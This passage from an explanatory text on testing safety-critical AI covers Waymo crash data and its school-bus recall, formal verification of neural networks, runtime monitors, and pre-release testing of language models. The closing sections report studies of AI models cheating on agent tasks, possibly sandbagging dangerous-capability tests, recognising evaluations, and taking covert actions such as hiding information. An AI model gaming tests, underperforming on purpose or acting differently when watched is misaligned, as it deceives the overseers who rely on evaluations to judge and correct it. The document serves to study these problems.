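An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, found a similar result. It counted 64 crashes serious enough for a police report in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* puts the crash rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers, and the injury crash rate 81 per cent below. The crash rate was 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, and 4 per cent higher in Austin. The Austin figure means very little because it rests on only about 555,000 miles, according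 to Collision Repair Mag. At the study's average human rate, drivers would have had about two crashes over that distance.

The injury figures are still biased because many driverless cars are empty and so have no occupants to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined crash reports that companies have to file with NHTSA and found nobody on board in 52 per cent of driverless crashes. Among the more severe crashes, 28 per cent of the driverless ones caused an injury, compared with 66 per cent of the human-driven ones. When Jang counted only occupied cars, the driverless figure rose to 44 per cent, so empty cars explained about 42 per cent of the gap. Waymo's airbag result, also an 82 per cent reduction, is valuable because whether an airbag opens depends less on how many people are in the car.

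Jang's results describe the mix of crashes, not their number per mile. In rear-end crashes, human drivers hit the car in front about as often as they were hit from behind, while driverless cars hit the car in front only about an eighth as often as they were hit. Jang had good reason to take the direction of impact from coded data on where the vehicles touched. A language model that read the companies' written accounts recognised the driverless car as the striking vehicle in only 7 of 26 cases, apparently because it followed the companies' framing.

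Waymo's mileage leaves questions about its death rate. Its published comparison groups deaths with serious injuries. At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, about three deaths would be expected in Waymo's 271 million miles, so even a record with none would only just support the claim that Waymo's rate is no higher. The national rate is also a poor benchmark for city streets because it includes motorways and country roads.

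Waymo had 9 head-on collisions in which an airbag opened, compared with the 13 it expected for human drivers. It had 19 secondary crashes, which follow an earlier collision, in which an airbag opened, compared with an expected 30. Neither difference is statistically significant. The "100 per cent" reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta doesn't mean much yet either, because human drivers would have had about two over the same distance, with a 15 per cent chance of having none. The cities in the data get little snow, so the record does not cover driving in it.

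The record is also an average over many software releases. If one release introduces a fault, failure-free miles on earlier releases can hide it. A fault that makes a vehicle break a traffic law without causing a crash will not appear in crash statistics.

### Passing stopped school buses

US drivers generally must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, and wait, because children may be crossing. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on.

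Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the regulator, NHTSA. Its software already had a feature to keep its cars from obstructing priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. On 20 August 2025 the company released an update that changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car to clear the road.

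As at Warsaw, a rule that made sense against one hazard created another. The feature caused no such behaviour until engineers changed a different part of the software, so tests of the old release could not have exposed the fault. Tests of the new release would have needed enough encounters with school buses stopped in the right positions for long enough. If one such encounter in 1,500 went wrong, a team would need about 4,500 of them, on the road or in a realistic simulation, for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the failure at least once. Waymo has not published how it tested the August release around school buses.

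The release was in wide use by mid-September. On 22 September a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a bus and then drove on before the stop arm had folded back. Waymo's monitoring recorded the event, and engineers later recognised it as the first of its kind. In October the company noticed that its cars were passing school buses more often, and its engineers found the cause. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after a media report about one incident (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

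Waymo decided on 30 October to send out a correction ahead of its normal schedule. It reports that the correction passed validation, and it updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. On 10 December it filed a recall of those 3,067 vehicles, all of which it owned. By then it knew of 12 traffic citations for this behaviour and no collisions.

The school district in Austin, Texas, whose buses carry cameras that film passing cars, reported more incidents. In a letter of 20 November it listed 19 since the start of the school year, including five in November after Waymo's updates. In one, a car drove past while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to stop driving near schools at pick-up and drop-off times, and Waymo refused, according to Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School*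 (2026). By late January 2026 the district had counted 23 incidents, and Atlanta's schools had counted nine since May 2025.

Waymo's chief safety officer said the company was confident its cars did better around school buses than human drivers. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* (2026) reports that he pointed to the more than 10,000 violations a year by humans that the Austin district had been recording. But Austin has far more human drivers than Waymo cars. Comparing them requires knowing how many stopped buses each group met, and Waymo has not published that.

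The NTSB, which cannot order changes, began its own inquiry in January. Its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an incident that shows correcting the August fault was not enough. On 12 January, two months after the update, an empty Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus that was loading students. It then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who advises the cars: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo did.

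The car had been more careful around the bus than most of the people nearby, until a human assistant gave it the wrong answer. A simulation of the driving software alone could easily miss this, because the engineers would have to supply the assistant's replies and might well assume they were correct. Boeing made a similar assumption about pilots and MCAS. To test whether assistants reply correctly, Waymo would have to show real assistants the pictures they get from the cars, under the same time pressure, and count their mistakes. The software may also have had difficulty recognising the lights. Lung and Carlson report that Waymo and the school district had met in December to review data on light patterns.

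On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo completed the update. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, and is also meant to find the causes of the later incidents.

The update may have had an effect even though most of the incidents came after it, because the school term before it lasted only about three months and the period since has been much longer. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. CBS News counted at least four violations in roughly the first two months after the update. At two a month, about ten would be expected in the school months since March, so zero violations would be strong evidence that something had improved. But police do not issue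 a citation for every violation, and NHTSA has not published the dates of the incidents it counted.

The NTSB has not yet named a probable cause. It said in January 2026 that its investigation could take 12 to 14 months, which would put its findings in early 2027.

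## Proving properties of a network, and limiting the harm when it fails

Road tests and evaluations on held-out patient data check a model on only a sample of its possible inputs, while formal verification of a neural network covers every input in a stated set. An engineer gives a verification tool the network, a set of inputs, and a property that the output must have. The tool may prove that no input in the set violates the property, find a counterexample that does, or run out of time without an answer.

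### A proof by hand

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) explains its verification method using a network with one input, two hidden neurons and one output. The invented network below has the same layout. Its input, x, is a patient's temperature minus 37 °C, and its output is a risk score.

- Neuron A = max(0, x)
- Neuron B = max(0, −x)
- Score = A + B

The function max(0, …), called a rectified linear unit or ReLU, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. Neuron A therefore responds to fever and neuron B to a low temperature.

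Suppose that the score must never exceed 1.5 for a patient within one degree of normal. *Bound propagation* carries the range of the input through the network, layer by layer. If x lies between −1 and 1, then A and B each lie between 0 and 1, and their sum lies between 0 and 2. Since 2 is more than 1.5, bound propagation has not proved the property, although the property is true. The calculation allowed A and B to both be 1, which would require a patient to have a fever and a low temperature at the same time.

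One remedy is to split the input range at 0. When x is between 0 and 1, B is always 0 and A is at most 1, so the score is at most 1. When x is between −1 and 0, A is always 0 and B is at most 1, so the score is again at most 1. The two halves cover the whole range, which completes the proof.

Another remedy is to write the bounds in terms of x. For x between −1 and 1, A is never above the line (x + 1)/2, and B is never above (1 − x)/2. When the tool adds the two lines, x cancels out, which shows that the score is at most 1 without splitting. If the limit had been 0.8, the tool could have tried x = 1, got a score of 1, and reported that input as a counterexample.

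Splitting takes much more computation in larger networks. Each ReLU is either active or inactive, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues show that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network. Practical tools are designed to use tight bounds to determine whether most neurons are active or inactive, and to split only on the rest.

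### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers first calculated a huge table of the best advice for each situation. A set of neural networks then compressed the table by a factor of about 1,000, according to *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022). The prototype had 45 networks and chose among them based on its previous advice and the time until the two aircraft would be at the same height. Each network received the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, along with both aircraft's speeds. It then output one of five instructions: carry on, turn weakly left, turn weakly right, turn strongly left or turn strongly right.

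These networks suited formal verification because they were small and each input had a physical meaning, so engineers could write down what the output should be. Earlier specialised tools had handled networks with 10 to 20 hidden neurons, while each ACAS Xu network had 300. Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that the prototype would always advise carrying on if the other aircraft was far enough away, and never if it was close and on a collision course.

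Researchers still use the same networks to compare tools. The original calculations took between seconds and days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools answered all 186 ACAS Xu questions within a limit of 116 seconds per question. The winning tool took about two seconds for many of them. The property held in 139 cases and failed in 47.

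### Size, speed and wrong answers

The main part of the 2026 competition had 3,373 problems and 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems (94 per cent), 1,182 of them by finding a counterexample. It calculates straight-line bounds like those in the example on graphics processors, and splits the problem into smaller cases where the bounds are too loose.

The largest network was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The winner proved all 18 properties of this network, which qualifies the National Academies' view that such methods do not scale to large networks. But some of these properties allowed only a single pixel to change, and size is only one source of difficulty. One of the competition report's lead authors chose a set of 60 problems about much smaller image classifiers to include hard cases, and the winner solved 38 of them.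 On 45 problems about recognising traffic signs, no tool proved any property, though the winner found counterexamples to 36.

Verification tools are programs and have faults too. In one competition, a right answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150, yet eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Of the 1,135 errors, the winner made one and Agate, an unfinished tool, made 955 because of a late bug in the way it wrote out counterexamples.

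Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claimed proof is harder to check. Competition organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they accept a claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. On 200 problems about vision transformers, a type of image model, the tenth-placed tool claimed to have proved every property, while the next best proved 123. That could be a real advance, but the people who set the problems had removed most of those with counterexamples, and they warn that this set may therefore fail to expose unsound tools. An engineer who relies on a proof should at least run a second, separately written tool. Ladner and colleagues want every tool to eventually produce a proof that other software can check.

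A separate proof checker would also help with tools such as Vibecheck, which came second with no recorded wrong answers. Two researchers produced Vibecheck in two months with an AI coding assistant, and a checker would make it less important who or what wrote the tool.

### What a proof leaves open

A proof about a network's output may not establish that the aircraft is safe. A property such as "if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, advise a turn" concerns one decision, but avoiding a collision takes a series of them, and each turn changes the situation for the next decision.

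Bak and Tran tested the whole series by working backwards from every situation in which the two aircraft were at the same height and less than 500 feet apart. For each possible piece of advice, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, and kept only the positions from which the networks would have given that advice. They repeated this step until no earlier positions remained, which would prove safety, or until the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range. In the second case, they had found a complete path from a normal start to a collision. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid, and made the grid finer when the rounded system failed.

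They found collisions in the original, unrounded prototype too, even under the generous assumptions of perfect sensors, immediate obedience to every instruction, and another aircraft that flew straight at constant speed. The result concerns an early prototype, and the rounded system was provably safe under tighter limits on the aircraft's own speed. The result still shows that an aircraft can collide with another even when engineers have proved sensible properties of each network controlling it. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) draw the same general lesson in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, that a proof about a model helps only if engineers can connect it to a requirement on the system.

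The inputs a tool checks may also differ from those the system receives in use. In one group of competition problems, which concerns a robot's camera, the winner proved 93 of the 100 properties, but these cover only tiny movements, such as a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre. Another group concerns networks that classify sentences, including questions to a medical chatbot. Software turns each sentence and its paraphrases into lists of 30 numbers, and the tool checks the smallest box that contains those lists. The winner found counterexamples in 662 of 1,080 boxes. A counterexample is harmless if no sentence would produce that list of numbers. Even when a tool proves the property for a whole box, the proof does not cover new paraphrases that fall outside it.

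A correct proof may also not hold on a real computer. Many verification methods reason about exact numbers, while a computer rounds after each operation, and two computers may add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different results. The competition's organisers had to fix the software version and type of processor used to check counterexamples, and they accept that borderline cases might give different results on other systems. In the temperature example, the highest possible score is 1. A limit of 1.5 leaves room for rounding, but with a limit of exactly 1, a rounding error could violate a property that the tool had correctly proved. Engineers should therefore prove the property with some margin, using the final version of the network. If they later compress its numbers to fit a smaller chip, they need a new proof because the network has changed.

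### Why nobody can prove "detects every pedestrian"

A verification tool needs a mathematical description of the set of inputs. "Temperature within one degree of normal" is easy to write down. But a camera image is a list of perhaps a million brightness values, and nobody knows a formula that separates the lists showing a pedestrian from all the others. The pedestrian may be a child in a costume or a man half hidden behind a van. The National Academies raise the same problem for the statement that there is a car in an image. Anyone who had such a formula could use it as the detector instead of the network.

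Engineers can state a narrower property, such as that if the network detects the pedestrian in this particular photograph, it will still detect her when every pixel becomes slightly lighter or darker. This rules out some kinds of interference, but it doesn't cover a different pedestrian, or the same one a step further on. Requiring more stability can also make a network less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe two image classifiers of the same design that researchers trained to make such proofs possible. One, trained to withstand changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range, was right on 84 per cent of test pictures. The other, trained for 8/255, was right on 57 per cent, and a tool could prove that its answer was both right and stable for only 35 per cent of the pictures.

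Another approach is to train a second network to generate the pictures. In one set of competition problems, a generator turns five numbers into a picture of a vehicle on the road. One number sets the distance to the vehicle and the other four vary the surroundings. The tool can then check whether a network estimates the distance correctly for all values of those numbers within a given range. But the proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce, so somebody still has to show that they resemble real roads.

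For the triage alarm, a useful property would be that the risk score never falls when the breathing rate rises above 30 and everything else stays the same. A proof would rule out one dangerous kind of mistake for every combination of readings in the stated range. It would not show that the model finds 84 per cent of deteriorating patients, because that depends on which patients arrive.

### A monitor and a simpler backup

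Neither tests nor proofs will remove every fault from a trained model, so engineers also design the system to stay safe when the model is wrong. A common design is the Simplex architecture, which Zheng and colleagues recommend for systems with learned components. The learned controller normally runs the machine, while a runtime monitor checks for danger and, when necessary, switches control to a simpler backup controller that engineers have verified. Much of the safety argument then depends on the monitor, the switch and the backup controller, all of which can be small pieces of conventional code.

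The monitor has to switch to the backup controller while the backup can still prevent an accident. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres a second (72 km/h) and the backup controller brakes at 5 metres per second squared. Stopping takes 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres. If switching takes half a second, the car covers another 10 metres, so the monitor must switch when an obstacle is 50 metres away. If a wet road halves the braking, stopping takes 80 metres. A monitor still set to 50 metres would let the car hit the obstacle at about 14 metres a second, even though every component worked as designed.

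The monitor also depends on the obstacle being detected. If it relies on the same camera network that missed a pedestrian, it will calculate safe distances as if the pedestrian were not there. Zheng and colleagues want learned components to report "unknown" when their evidence is poor, so that later components do not treat a guess as a fact. Giving the monitor a separate sensor, such as radar, offers better protection because it may detect what the camera network missed.

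The backup's action must be safe in the circumstances. Stopping is usually safer than driving on, but stopping on a railway crossing puts a car in more danger. In the triage alarm, the old early warning score could serve as a backup and call a nurse regardless of the model's output. It would catch some patients the model missed, but it would also cause more false alarms.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

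A monitor can also look for inputs on which the model is likely to be wrong. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic sign detector for European roads. The model may fail on a Chinese sign, which lies outside its operating conditions, on a rare European sign, which lies within them but may appear in too few training pictures, or on a sign that it failed to learn even though the training pictures showed it. A monitor that compares new pictures with the training pictures has a good chance of flagging the Chinese sign. It will probably miss the sign that the model failed to learn, because similar pictures were in the training data.

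Novelty detectors that use the network's own internal features can also miss new objects because, as the National Academies explain, networks learn only the features they need for their training task. A network that had learned to tell cars from lorries by length alone would treat a horse-drawn carriage of the right length as an ordinary car. Training on more varied data makes this less likely, but cannot guarantee that the network has learned a feature that distinguishes the next new object.

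Most detectors score how unusual an input is, and engineers have to choose the score at which to raise a flag. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 of every 10,000 patients are unlike those in the triage model's training data, and that a flag prompts a nurse to assess the patient herself. Nurses respond to fewer flags as false alarms accumulate.

| Setting | Unfamiliar patients flagged | Ordinary patients flagged | Share of flags that are right | Share of flags nurses answer | Unfamiliar patients a nurse assesses |
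|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious about flagging | 60 | 50 | 55% | 95% | 57 |
| Middle | 90 | 495 | 15% | 80% | 72 |
| Quick to flag | 99 | 1,980 | 5% | 50% | 50 |

The detector setting that is quickest to flag misses only one unfamiliar patient, but it protects the fewest patients because nurses ignore half its flags. A team that tested only the detector would choose that setting. To find the best setting, the team has to measure how nurses respond on working wards, and measure again after the nurses have worked with the flags for some months.

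The best setting also depends on how the car responds when it flags an unfamiliar object. A car can tolerate many false flags if each one only slows it down for a few seconds, but a false flag that makes it brake hard on a motorway is itself dangerous. The National Academies favour mild responses that also gather information, such as slowing down, turning up the headlights, or giving an unknown object a wide berth.

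### Programs that fail together

Redundant channels are separate components that do the same job, so one can cover for another. They help most if they fail on different inputs. In the 1986 experiment mentioned in the previous section, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail on different inputs. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before entering the experiment.

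In the million tests that followed, six versions never failed, and the average version failed about 700 times. In 1,255 tests, two or more versions failed together. If the versions had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened in only about 130 tests. In two tests, eight versions failed at once. Some programmers had made the same mistake, while others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same awkward inputs.

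Redundancy still helped. With majority voting, the average group of three versions would have failed about 37 times in the million tests, 19 times less often than the average single version. If the versions had failed independently, the group would have failed about once. An engineer who multiplied the individual failure rates would therefore have overstated the benefit more than thirtyfold.

Critics, including Algirdas Avižienis, a leading advocate of separately written versions, objected that the programmers were students and that the development and acceptance testing fell short of industrial practice. The acceptance test was weak, because a program that fails 7 times in 10,000 has an 87 per cent chance of passing all 200 tests. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that their critics' own experiments had also used students, and that they had claimed only that engineers cannot assume separate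 versions fail independently. The second point is convincing. Better programmers and longer tests would leave fewer faults, but the remaining faults would probably lie in the hardest parts of the problem, where separate teams' programs are likely to fail together. The experiment cannot show how much redundancy helps in a professional project.

There is more reason to expect shared failures from trained models than from programs written by two teams, who at least think separately. Two networks trained on the same hospital's records learn from the same wrong labels and get no examples of the rare patients missing from those records, even if their designs differ.

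Suppose two triage models each miss 16 per cent of deteriorating patients. If their misses are independent, both models miss the same patient in 2.6 per cent of cases (0.16 × 0.16). Now suppose 10 per cent of deteriorating patients have readings that look normal, and both models miss all of them. Even if their other misses are independent, both models now miss the same patient in 10.4 per cent of cases, about four times as many.

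These shared misses are common enough to count, unlike the very rare failures of flight software. Among 300 deteriorating patients in a held-out set, the team would expect about 8 joint misses if the models' errors were independent and about 31 if both models missed the same hidden group. If the count is near 31, a third model trained on the same readings will probably add little. A channel that uses other information, such as a blood test or a nurse's worry about the patient, has a better chance of finding deteriorating patients whose readings look normal.

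### People as the backup

Many designs rely on a person to notice when the machine is wrong. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why this is hard. Even motivated people cannot watch closely for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. They also lose skills they seldom practise, yet they must take over in unusual situations, which demand the most skill. A more reliable machine makes both problems worse, because its supervisor has less to do.

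In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the car's software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Its designers had not allowed for people who cross away from a marked crossing. When the software determined, 1.2 seconds before impact, that a collision was imminent, it delayed braking for another second. Uber had built in this delay because of false alarms and relied on the operator to act in the meantime, but she had been looking at her phone.

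The car also had a redundant channel, an emergency braking system fitted by its manufacturer, Volvo, but Uber disconnected it whenever Uber's software was driving. In Volvo's later simulations, the braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the accident.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, but it also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and for doing too little about the complacency that automation produces. People who do respond can still make mistakes, as the 737 MAX pilots and Waymo's remote assistant did.

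A team that relies on human intervention should test it like any other component. It can introduce faults without warning, in a simulator or under supervision, both early and late in a shift, and record how often people notice them and respond correctly and in time. By the 3/n rule, 60 unannounced faults without a missed response would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that people fail to respond no more than about once in 20 times. If the safety claim requires people to be more reliable than that, the team needs to run more trials or make the design less dependent on human intervention.

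## Testing general-purpose models before release

The triage model produces one score, and each collision-avoidance network chooses among five instructions, but a general-purpose model can do many kinds of task. Developers train a large language model, the best-known type, to predict the next word of a text and then to follow instructions. The same model can summarise a patient's notes, answer a question about a drug and write a computer program. An agent is a general-purpose model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a hospital's ordering system, so that it can carry out a task in many steps.

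Suppose the three hospitals add an assistant of this kind to their alarm. A nurse can type any question about a patient, and the assistant reads the notes, answers, and can order a blood test.

### Why the earlier methods fit badly

The team cannot divide the assistant's operating conditions into classes, as Wiesbrock does for a railway line, because nurses can type anything, including questions about doses, a broken printer or their own headaches. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) proposes a test plan for assistants in healthcare software and counts advice outside the product's stated purpose as a risk, even if the advice is correct. The team therefore needs test questions that the assistant should decline as well as ones it should answer.

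A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer in one run and a wrong one in the next. Even after ten right answers out of ten, the true error rate could be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The supplier may also replace the model with a newer version. Zhou points out that the assistant can then behave differently even though nobody has changed the hospital's own code.

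Testing also requires a way to decide which answers are right, which testers call a test oracle. For the old score, the oracle is the scoring table, and for the triage model it is what happened to the patient. A summary of a patient's notes has no such reference, and two doctors may disagree about whether a missing detail matters. Nobody can read 100,000 summaries, so teams often use a second language model to judge them. Suppose 10 summaries in 10,000 leave out something dangerous, and the second model catches 9 of them but also flags 1 per cent of the sound ones. It will flag about 109 summaries, and about 100 of those flags will be wrong.

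Long tasks add another difficulty. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and errors are independent, its chance of completing 100 steps without an error is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

To complete 95 per cent of such tasks without an error, it would have to get 99.95 per cent of steps right.

Errors are seldom independent, so the true share of error-free tasks may be higher or lower than 37 per cent. Suppose half the tasks are easy, and the agent makes an error on 0.1 per cent of steps in easy tasks and 1.9 per cent in hard ones. The average is still 1 per cent, but 53 per cent of tasks contain no error, because the errors cluster in the hard ones. An agent that notices and repairs nine errors out of ten would finish about 90 per cent of tasks correctly. But an agent that opens the wrong patient's record at step 5 may carry out the remaining 95 steps without further error, all for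 the wrong patient. A tester who checked each step separately, with the right record open, would miss this failure.

The team therefore has to test whole tasks. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 262 papers, reaches the same conclusion because agents often fail because of how their planning, memory, tools and users interact. The survey also shows that methods for checking whether a result stays valid over time are scarce. It classed only 14 of the papers as mainly about this, compared with 105 mainly about agents' behaviour.

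### What a pass shows

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of scoring them. A high score shows that the model can do similar tasks when they are presented in the same form. In medicine, that form is often a complete description of a patient followed by a question.

Real users do not give a model a complete description of their problem. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave each of 1,298 people in the UK one of ten medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and how urgently to seek care. Some could consult one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. Given the full scenario, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases. They did no better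 than the control group at this or at choosing the right level of care.

The conversations showed that this happened because people left out symptoms and did not reliably choose the right condition when a model offered several. The researchers also had a second language model play the patient. These simulated patients did better than real people, so they cannot replace a trial with people. The three models tested (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are now old. Newer ones may ask better questions, and the gap may have narrowed, but only another trial with real users could show that.

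In *adversarial testing*, or red teaming, experts try to make the model misbehave. For example, they look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. One success proves that a weakness exists, but finding nothing shows only that these experts did not find one with their methods in the time they had. Red teaming also does not measure how often the model fails in ordinary use, because the experts do not choose prompts to resemble that use. Developers also rerun known jailbreaks on each new version, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). These reruns can detect an old weakness that has returned, but they cannot reveal a new one.

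For *agent tasks in closed environments*, testers give an agent a job on a computer cut off from the outside world, and a program usually checks the result. A pass means that the program accepted the result, which the agent may have produced by cheating.

METR, a non-profit that measures what agents can do, met this problem in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on more than 100 programming tasks. METR reports a "50 per cent time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that Sol broke the rules or exploited loopholes more than any public model METR had evaluated. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted those attempts:

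| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*). Even a reliable 50% time horizon would be of little use to a hospital, which cannot accept an assistant that succeeds only half the time.

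In *outside evaluation*, people who did not build the model run the same kinds of test. These evaluators include METR and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). A good result means that a team with its own methods and less reason to want the model to pass found no serious problem in the time and with the access it had. The result is stronger evidence if the evaluators can see how the model reached its answers. METR, for example, could read Sol's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

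Some of these tests look for dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons. A low score is reassuring, but it is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability, because the testers may have given it poor tools or instructions, or it may have underperformed deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed little change in biological ability since GPT-6 Astra, while one outside evaluator found large improvements and another found mixed results. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, suspects sandbagging. Differences between the tests could also produce this disagreement without any deception, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

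### When the test itself has faults

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from real open-source software. A model has to write a fix for each, and test cases check whether it works. Human programmers had supposedly removed the bad problems before the benchmark's release, and developers then competed on it for well over a year.

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems from a coding benchmark that models often failed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4 per cent of these problems (about 82, or 16 per cent of the benchmark) had test cases that reject correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, the same kind of leakage that can spoil a held-out set of patients. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful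 measure of coding ability.

One fault lowers the score by marking correct work wrong, and the other raises it when a model has memorized the published correction. The two effects do not necessarily cancel out. Near the top of the scale, a gain of a few points may reflect better memory of the answers instead of better programming.

OpenAI's audit was good at finding tests that are too strict because it looked at problems that models often failed. It was less likely to find tests that are too lenient, since models pass those. Lenient tests are more dangerous for a hospital, so the team should have clinicians examine a random sample of the assistant's answers that passed, as well as all those that failed. The team should also write some of its own questions and keep them off the internet.

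### Models that recognise a test

A correct test can still mislead if the model behaves differently during testing than it does after release. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is being tested.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They had trained two models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from the user. In tests, the training cut the rate of covert actions from 13 to 0.4 per cent for one model and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for the other. But the models' written reasoning sometimes mentioned that the situation looked like a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers altered the reasoning to strengthen the model's belief that it was being tested,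 and more common when they weakened that belief. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

Models can easily identify most current tests. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9 to 100 per cent of the records from six groups of standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real conversations. It relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

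A model may be able to recognise a test when asked, yet not think about it unprompted. In the same study, the model's reasoning mentioned a test of its alignment (whether it acts as people intend) in 27 per cent of runs designed to tempt it into scheming, but never in the tests of ability. A model can also recognise a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier, given only a model's internal activity, could separate test prompts from prompts in real use for all six models studied. Its AUC was above 0.7 for each model, well above guessing but far from perfect.

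Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on it are separate abilities. Both findings are compatible with those of OpenAI and Apollo, whose tests gave the models a reason to hide something. A model answering a question about kidney function has less reason to change its answer if it suspects a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, calls on anyone who bases a safety claim on benchmarks to state which kind of awareness they measured.

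Testers with access to a model's internals can adjust its internal activity directly. Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved during the test as it did with real users. The researchers knew what the hidden behaviour was, so they could check whether the method revealed it. Testers of an ordinary model don't know this in advance, so an unchanged result after the adjustment could mean either that the model had no hidden behaviour or that the adjustment did not work.

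*A Calibrated Instrument* cites a 2026 Anthropic document in which an external evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated. OpenAI reports, in a passage quoted by thezvi, that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

### Replaying real conversations

One way to make a test harder for a model to recognise is to build it from real conversations. Williams and colleagues took users' conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, removed identifying details, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 per cent of these simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real conversations.

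The developer can also check the method's forecasts after release. Across several releases, the researchers found 13 cases in which the rate of one kind of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of them, and a set of deliberately difficult prompts did so in 7.

Predicting the rates themselves was harder. Before looking at how GPT-5.4 behaved in use, the researchers forecast how often it would show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Across all 20, the forecast was no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue.

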